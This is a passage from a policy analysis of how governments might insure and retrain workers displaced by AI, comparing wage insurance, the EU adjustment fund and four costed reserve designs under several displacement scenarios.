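Wage insurance pays displaced workers only if they take a new job at a lower wage. Under TAA it covered half the gap between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000, and required no training. A 55-year-old who went from a $48,000 job to a $36,000 one would get $6,000 a year, bringing their pay to $42,000 until the $10,000 ran out after 20 months.

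Only workers aged 50 and over qualified for wage insurance. People laid off at 49 and at 50 have much the same prospects, so a sudden difference in how they fare at the cutoff probably comes from the insurance. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance*, found that eligible workers were 8 to 17 percent more likely to have a job in the first two years after a layoff, but the difference then faded to nothing. Over four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more in total, mainly because they were out of work for less time.

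The government also saved money, since workers collected fewer benefits and paid more tax. Hyman and colleagues conclude that the program pays for itself even under conservative assumptions. The saving depends on what workers would otherwise have received. In this program that was up to 130 weeks of income support plus a costly course, so each early return to work saved a great deal. The same payment would save much less if it were added to ordinary unemployment insurance, which pays benefits for a much shorter time.

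Earlier studies of Canadian and German schemes found weaker results, with no big effect on how quickly people returned to work, according to the Financial Times column *What if the government insured you against a pay cut?* The Canadian trial, run in the 1990s, deserves some weight because researchers randomly chose which displaced workers received the offer. It was also more generous, covering 75 percent of the pay gap for up to two years, although people had to find full-time work within about six months to qualify. American and Canadian workers had different alternatives, which may explain part of the difference in results, but nobody has tested this directly.

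Hyman, Kovak and Leive explain their wage insurance results with a model of one worker's job search that takes the available jobs as given. That is reasonable when a small program helps a few thousand people. If AI leads millions of insured workers to apply for the same jobs, some will take jobs that others would have gotten, and total employment will rise by less than the study implies. The evidence also does not cover young people, for whom a quick move into lower-paid work might be worse than a year of training. Leibenluft would reserve wage insurance mainly for older workers.

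### Europe's fund

The European Union created its Globalisation Adjustment Fund for workers hurt by changes in world trade, but it no longer requires trade to be the cause of the job losses. Under rules adopted in 2021, a national government can apply when at least 200 people lose their jobs in a restructuring, down from 1,000 when the fund began in 2007. The losses must normally occur within four months at one company and its suppliers, or within six months across smaller firms in the same industry and region. The rules list automation and digitisation among the possible causes, so AI layoffs can already qualify.

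The fund pays at least 60 percent of the cost of training, job-search help and grants for starting a business, and the national government pays the rest. It doesn't replace unemployment benefits.

The fund stayed small even after it dropped the proof of cause. By 2024 it had offered about €700 million to roughly 170,000 workers, or about €4,100 each. That averages around €40 million a year across the whole EU. Governments claimed far less than the yearly ceiling of €186 million in 2018 prices. In 2024 EU leaders cut the ceiling to €30 million a year through 2027, when the budget period ends. At €4,100 each, that would help fewer than 10,000 workers a year.

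Governments may choose not to apply because they must assemble a case for each set of layoffs, fund their share, and wait for the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states to approve the rest. National programs are usually quicker. AI job losses can also easily fall below the threshold, since an insurer that leaves 150 posts empty over three years has no mass layoff to report.

In April 2025 the Commission proposed extending the fund to people who are about to lose their jobs in a restructuring. Workers could then start training before their pay stopped.

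### Proving that AI took the job

Investigators of import cases could check customs records and ask a factory's customers whether they had switched to imports. Job losses from AI can be harder to trace. Suppose an insurer cuts its claims staff from 50 to 35. Software now reads the forms, but the insurer also lost some business that year and moved six posts to India, and the remaining clerks do different work from before. Only the insurer's managers know how much each change mattered, and they may not agree.

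The insurer may also slant its answer, as any firm might when the answer affects its taxes or share price. Other workers lose their jobs indirectly, such as translators whose agency never bought AI but closes because its clients now use it.

The Century Foundation's plan to extend TAA to technology and policy changes would simplify eligibility by having the Department of Labor keep a list of occupations affected by automation. Workers in those occupations would submit some information about their particular job loss. Leibenluft would go further and make workers in high-risk occupations automatically eligible when they lose their jobs, with a fixed deadline for approving aid. Under this proposal, most support would go to all displaced workers, whatever the cause, with a smaller supplement for those displaced by AI.

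Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 people lose their jobs in a year, 20,000 of them because of AI, and that support costs $30,000 per person. A program that investigates each firm approves 40 percent of the AI cases and wrongly approves 5 percent of the others. A program that uses an occupation list approves 75 percent of the AI cases but also wrongly approves 20 percent of the others.

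| Rule | AI cases paid (of 20,000) | Others paid (of 80,000) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate each firm | 8,000 | 4,000 | $360 million |
| Occupation list | 15,000 | 16,000 | $930 million |
| Pay everyone | 20,000 | 80,000 | $3 billion |

Investigation is cheap because it leaves out 12,000 of the people the fund is meant to help. Paying everyone costs $3 billion, five times the $600 million that a perfect test would cost.

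That comparison changes as displacement grows. If AI caused 80,000 of the 100,000 job losses, a fund with a perfect test would spend $2.4 billion, and paying everyone would still cost $3 billion, only 25 percent more. The investigations would leave out 48,000 displaced workers. A cause test therefore saves less money as more people need the fund. A fund could sensibly start with an occupation list and drop it once job loss was widespread enough to set off a national trigger.

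Some AI proposals would adjust benefits to the scale of job loss. *Resilient by Design* would extend unemployment benefits and offer retraining and wage insurance to people displaced by AI, then shift the emphasis to a guaranteed income if joblessness became widespread and lasting. *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, from the AI policy research center GovAI, more cautiously recommends studying how to design an automation assistance program that could expand as job losses grow.

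### Retraining people exposed to AI

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 72 percent of the economists backed retraining for workers. The mixed record of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) gives some reason to doubt retraining, but newer research on workers exposed to AI is fairly encouraging.

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), by Hyman and three other economists, uses records of 1.6 million spells of training in general federal job programs between 2012 and 2023 to compare trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. Training raised the earnings of workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, but by about 25 percent less than for less exposed workers. Exposed workers who trained specifically for AI-heavy occupations gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general courses. The economists estimate that workers in 25 to 40 percent of occupations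 could raise their pay by moving into more AI-intensive work.

Nearly all of that training took place before AI could do much office work. The results show that exposed workers can learn new jobs when those jobs exist, but not whether a bookkeeper who retrains as a paralegal in 2027 will find that work automated by 2029. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* raises the concern that whole industries may become obsolete, leaving people no similar work to move into.

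The training courses with the strongest evidence behind them are "sectoral" programs, in which providers choose industries that are already hiring, teach the skills those employers want and help with placement. Economists including Lawrence Katz have found large and lasting gains for participants. These programs are expensive and depend on strong demand somewhere in the economy, so they are a good use of money in a mild wave of job loss but a poor one if employers everywhere have stopped hiring.

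Workers also need income while they study. The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which Senator Wyden and three colleagues introduced in the U.S. Senate in October, would create a "transition wage" program for people in retraining. It would also require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of regular unemployment benefits.

### What transition insurance might cost

Robert Litan, an economist who helped develop the idea of wage insurance in the 1980s, returned to the subject in autumn 2026 with a costed proposal for the Brookings Institution. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* presents insurance as a way to protect workers from AI disruption.

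By a rough estimate, extending wage insurance on the old TAA terms to displaced workers of any age, whatever the cause of their job loss, would cost about $8.5 billion for each year's displaced workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 2.5 million displaced workers a year, and about two-thirds were working again when it surveyed them. The estimate assumes that half of those took a pay cut and that each of them collected the full $10,000. Many would collect less, and any savings on unemployment benefits would reduce the net cost further.

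On the same assumptions, Goldman's 1.5 million extra displaced workers a year would add about $5 billion to the cost of wage insurance, and the 6 million a year in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would add $20 billion. Income support at the peak would cost $31 billion a year in Goldman's forecast and $413 billion in the extreme scenario. The cost of wage insurance is much easier to predict because each person's benefit is capped and only people who find work receive it.

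Wage insurance pays only people who find new jobs, so it would help least in the worst case. If only a third of displaced workers found jobs in the extreme scenario instead of two-thirds, the extra cost of wage insurance would fall from $20 billion to $10 billion, while the number of people without income from work would rise. A fund could safely promise wage insurance from the start, but it would still have to keep most of its reserve for people who cannot find a job.

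## Four fund designs tested on the same waves

If most of a fund's money has to wait for people who cannot find a job, the government still has to decide how to hold it. Four designs cover the main approaches:

- Design A, the perpetual fund, holds $1 trillion and pays out 4 percent of it, or $40 billion a year, forever.
- Design B, the full reserve, holds $1.24 trillion and can spend all of it once a trigger starts payments.
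- Design C, the capped program, works like Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) on a larger budget. It has no savings and spends up to $5 billion a year.
- Design D, the starter reserve, holds $120 billion. A law already in force adds a levy on automation profits, with a rate that rises with unemployment, and lets the fund borrow.

The comparison below uses simple assumptions and is not a forecast. Each extra unemployed person receives $30,000 a year. In the three six-year waves costed earlier, payments rise evenly for three years, then fall evenly for three. A fourth wave stays at the extreme scenario's peak of $413 billion a year for ten years. The calculation excludes anything the reserves earn during a wave.

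| Design (billions of dollars) | Modest wave (need 15) | Substantial wave (need 122) | Extreme wave (need 1,240) | Extreme peak for ten years (need 4,130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Perpetual fund | 1,000 idle | 1,000 idle | 1,000 short, 1,000 idle | 3,730 short, 1,000 idle |
| B. Full reserve | 1,225 idle | 1,118 idle | Just enough | 2,890 short |
| C. Capped program | Enough | 92 short | 1,210 short | 4,080 short |
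| D. Starter reserve | 105 idle | 2 to raise late | 1,120 to raise late | 4,010 to raise late |

The perpetual fund pays out $40 billion a year, almost the $41 billion that workers need at the peak of the substantial wave. That is eight times what they need at the modest peak and about a tenth of what they need at the extreme one. Over the whole extreme wave, workers get $1 trillion less than they need while the fund still holds $1 trillion, because its rule protects the capital. Legislators would probably break that rule by the second year, and the fund would then work like a slightly smaller full reserve.

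The full reserve has no margin for a larger or longer wave. If pay for cognitive work hardly adjusts, unemployment in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario peaks at 15.2 percent instead of 11.9. A six-year wave with that higher peak would cost about $1.74 trillion, and the reserve would fall $500 billion short. If unemployment instead stays at the original 11.9 percent peak, the reserve lasts three years.

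The table also assumes that the trigger releases money as soon as workers need it. A trigger set at 5.5 percent unemployment would never start payments in the substantial wave, where unemployment peaks at 4.6 percent. At that peak, 1.4 million extra people would be out of work while the government was holding $1.24 trillion unspent. In the extreme wave, the same trigger would leave only about $55 billion of need unmet, at the beginning and the end.

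The capped program is enough for the modest wave, but it covers only an eighth of the substantial wave's peak and about 1 percent of the extreme wave's. Its $5 billion is already eleven times the $450 million a year that Congress allowed for TAA training and related services just before TAA's final year.

The starter reserve nearly covers the substantial wave. In the extreme wave it lasts about 16 months from the start, or three and a half months if unemployment jumps straight to the peak. The levy and the loans must be working by the time the reserve runs out, because they have to supply nine-tenths of the money.

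### Which design each rule picks

The comparison puts a price on each kind of failure. As before, a missing dollar costs $1 beyond the dollar the government didn't collect, and an idle dollar costs 20 cents. Money the starter reserve raises in a hurry costs an extra 25 cents per dollar, and for now we assume all of it arrives on time. Regret is again measured against the cheapest listed design in each wave.

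| Design (billions of dollars) | Cost, modest | Cost, substantial | Cost, extreme | Cost, ten-year peak | Largest regret, six-year waves | Largest regret, all four waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Perpetual fund | 200 | 200 | 1,200 | 3,930 | 1,200 | 2,930 |
| B. Full reserve | 245 | 224 | 0 | 2,890 | 245 | 1,890 |
| C. Capped program | 0 | 92 | 1,210 | 4,080 | 1,210 | 3,080 |
| D. Starter reserve | 21 | 1 | 280 | 1,000 | 280 | 280 |

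The choice depends on the rule and on whether the ten-year wave is on the list:

| Rule | Choice with six-year waves only | Choice with all four waves |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | D | D |
| Best worst case | B | D |
| Smallest maximum regret | B | D |
| Good enough, if that means a cost of $250 billion or less | B | B |

At the economists' odds given earlier (39, 47 and 14 percent), the expected cost is $48 billion for the starter reserve, $201 billion for the full reserve, $213 billion for the capped program and $340 billion for the perpetual fund. If half of the 14 percent goes to the ten-year wave instead, the starter reserve's expected cost roughly doubles to $98 billion, still less than a quarter of any other design's.

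The full reserve wins under the worst-case and regret rules by only $35 billion, and small changes in the prices of idle and late dollars reverse that. The starter reserve wins under both rules if an idle dollar costs more than 23 cents or a late dollar costs less than 22 cents. It wins easily if legislators would waste any surplus, because an idle dollar then costs a full dollar. If a late dollar costs 50 cents, however, the starter reserve's largest regret is $560 billion, compared with $245 billion for the full reserve in the six-year waves. With the ten-year wave included, the starter reserve's largest regret is still lower than the full reserve's $885 billion.

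Assigning a higher cost to each missing dollar doesn't change the comparison between these two designs in the six-year waves, because on paper neither leaves anyone unpaid. It makes the other two designs look much worse. The capped program has the lowest expected cost only if a missing dollar is valued at less than about 22 cents, which is hard to justify when families are losing their homes.

The "good enough" rule is the least stable. The starter reserve ties with the capped program when the limit is $100 billion and with the full reserve when the limit is $300 billion.

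Most of the starter reserve's advantage comes from the law rather than the savings. The same law with no reserve would have an expected cost of about $59 billion, only $11 billion more. But if the levy and the loans took 16 months to start, workers in the extreme wave would miss out on $120 billion. The reserve is meant to prevent that shortfall.

### Filling the funds

These costs leave out the difficulty of collecting the money. The Congressional Budget Office expects federal corporate taxes to raise $404 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. Congress would have to double that revenue for three years to fill the full reserve. Over the same period, it would have to raise the revenue by about four-fifths for the perpetual fund and by a tenth for the starter reserve.

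Taxes aimed only at AI are much too small to fund these reserves. Representative Casar's tax, at 3 percent of $200 billion in AI revenue, would take 20 years to fill the starter reserve and 200 years to fill the full one. Senator Kelly's idea of letting the Treasury put in the first money looks more realistic.

The taxes now before Congress could pay for only the capped program. The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, comes close to it. The bill would end a tax break that lets owners of AI data centers deduct the full cost of equipment at once, and each year the Treasury would move the extra revenue into a fund for training and other help. Workers would not have to show that AI was the main cause of their job loss, which avoids TAA's worst problem.

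Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that a similar change in another Warner bill would raise $6.3 billion to $6.9 billion a year from 2027 to 2030 and $3.7 billion in 2031, but lose money from 2034. Firms that can't deduct a cost today deduct it later, so most of the revenue is tax that the government would have collected later anyway. All three work for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposes the change, but the timing effect follows from how deductions work.

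The money would cover a $5 billion program for about four years. But Warner's fund could spend only what Congress appropriates, and both the transfers and the spending authority would end five years after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in early 2027 and a six-year wave began in 2029, the fund would close in early 2032, just as unemployment peaked.

### How the starter reserve could fail

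The levy might raise little in the months when the reserve runs out. Suppose lawmakers expect it to supply half of the $1.12 trillion needed in the extreme wave, with loans supplying the rest. Corporate tax receipts fell by 63 percent between 2007 and 2009. If the levy fell short by the same percentage, it would raise about $210 billion instead of $560 billion, and the loans would have to grow to about $910 billion. Workers would still get their full payments unless lenders refused to lend that much.

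The levy's base matters more than its rate. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that the AI tax base is too small and too elastic to raise much, since firms would cut their AI spending if it were taxed. It cites an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year. Support in a peak year would take about 3 percent of that in the substantial wave and about 30 percent in the extreme one. No government could plausibly collect 30 percent without driving much of the spending away.

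Casar's tax has two further problems as a model. According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a bill summary from the policy-tracking service PRIA, the rates would start to rise only when the U-4 unemployment rate passed 5 percent. U-4 adds people who have given up looking for work and usually runs a few tenths of a point above the official rate, so it might never pass 5 percent in the substantial wave. The Treasury could also suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, and unemployment of 11.9 percent might well qualify as one.

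A broader levy would do better. Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that taxing all capital income more effectively would raise more than a tax on AI alone, and that real revenue from a windfall tax may be years away. In the extreme scenario, taxing the $9.8 trillion of extra capital income at the top fifth's overall rate, which is 11 percentage points above the rate Dynan and colleagues assume for that income, would raise about $1.1 trillion more a year. Even if half of that income escaped the tax, the revenue from the rest would cover a peak year's costs.

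Ordinary taxes help less without such a change. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) projects that rapid AI growth would add as much as $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, five times the peak cost of the substantial wave and half that of the extreme one. The paper's rapid case looks much milder than the extreme scenario, which would bring in more revenue. But Congress would have many other uses for the money, and Iselin warns in Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) that current taxes on capital would leave much of the potential revenue uncollected.

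Congress could also repeal the law before anyone needed it. Dynan and colleagues point out that a president and narrow majorities in Congress can lower a tax rate. Repeal would leave only the $120 billion, and the extreme wave would then cost $1,120 billion instead of $280 billion. The law could also fail through neglect. Congress created a trust fund for TAA in 1974, but no administration ever put it into operation. A levy that starts immediately at a low rate would be harder to neglect, because tax officials would already have the forms and the list of payers.

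Lenders' doubts are the hardest weakness to judge. Borrowing the whole $1.12 trillion would add less than 4 percent of GDP to the federal debt, which lenders would probably accept. The greater danger is that they might demand higher interest on all federal debt. That debt is about the size of the economy, so one extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost around $300 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of the extreme peak. Gordon and Patel warn that interest costs already leave the government less room to respond to a wave of displacement. AI itself could raise or lower interest rates.

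Loans alone would be a poor plan in the ten-year wave. If the levy raised nothing, the debt would reach about $4.8 trillion at 4 percent interest, and interest would be about $190 billion a year, nearly half as much as workers received annually. The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund had the same problem on a smaller scale. The law would also need to exempt the loans from the federal debt limit, or a dispute over the limit could stop payments.

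All of these failures reduce the share of late money that arrives on time. Across all four waves, the starter reserve has the smallest maximum regret as long as at least roughly 60 percent of that money arrives on time. Below that, the full reserve does. A law with a 10 percent chance of repeal each year has a 59 percent chance of surviving five years, so even a modest risk of repeal is enough to erase the starter reserve's advantage. The full reserve also has political risks, because a Congress willing to repeal a levy might also spend $1.24 trillion that had sat unused for years.

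### Evidence for a different design

The capped program has a lower expected cost than the starter reserve only if the modest wave is more than about 80 percent likely and the extreme one is almost ruled out. Nobody could justify those odds today, but Korinek and colleagues think most of what separates their scenarios is measurable, including how widely firms use AI and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. If AI did about 2 percent of the economy's work at the end of 2027, and displaced workers were still finding jobs in about three months, the case for the capped program would be much stronger.

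Evidence that the full reserve is needed would probably come too late. If the extreme scenario became clear at the end of 2027, the government would have only about two years to collect $1.24 trillion. The case for building the reserve therefore has to rest on things people can learn sooner. One is that the starter reserve's law can't be relied on, for instance because Congress refuses to pass a levy without an expiry date or because lenders are already charging the government higher interest. Another is that a cheap source of money is available. If AI companies gave up 5 percent of their shares, as Sam Altman has suggested, the stake would be worth about $700 billion at the share prices used in Senator Sanders's estimate, which is more than half of the full reserve. But those shares could lose much of their value before workers needed the money.

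The perpetual fund makes sense if job losses are slow and permanent. In Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario, employment is 6 percent lower after thirty years. That is about 10 million people at today's employment, and supporting them would cost nearly $300 billion a year indefinitely. A $1 trillion fund could support only 1.3 million of them. If the losses grew evenly, they would exceed that number after about four years. Supporting all 10 million would take a fund of more than $7 trillion, about the size of the one Sanders has proposed.

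A slow loss would at least leave time to build such a fund, and the starter reserve's levy could begin to fill it. Signs of such a loss would be a growing number of displaced workers still jobless after two or three years, even as new job losses slow, and falling employment among people aged 25 to 54 outside a recession.
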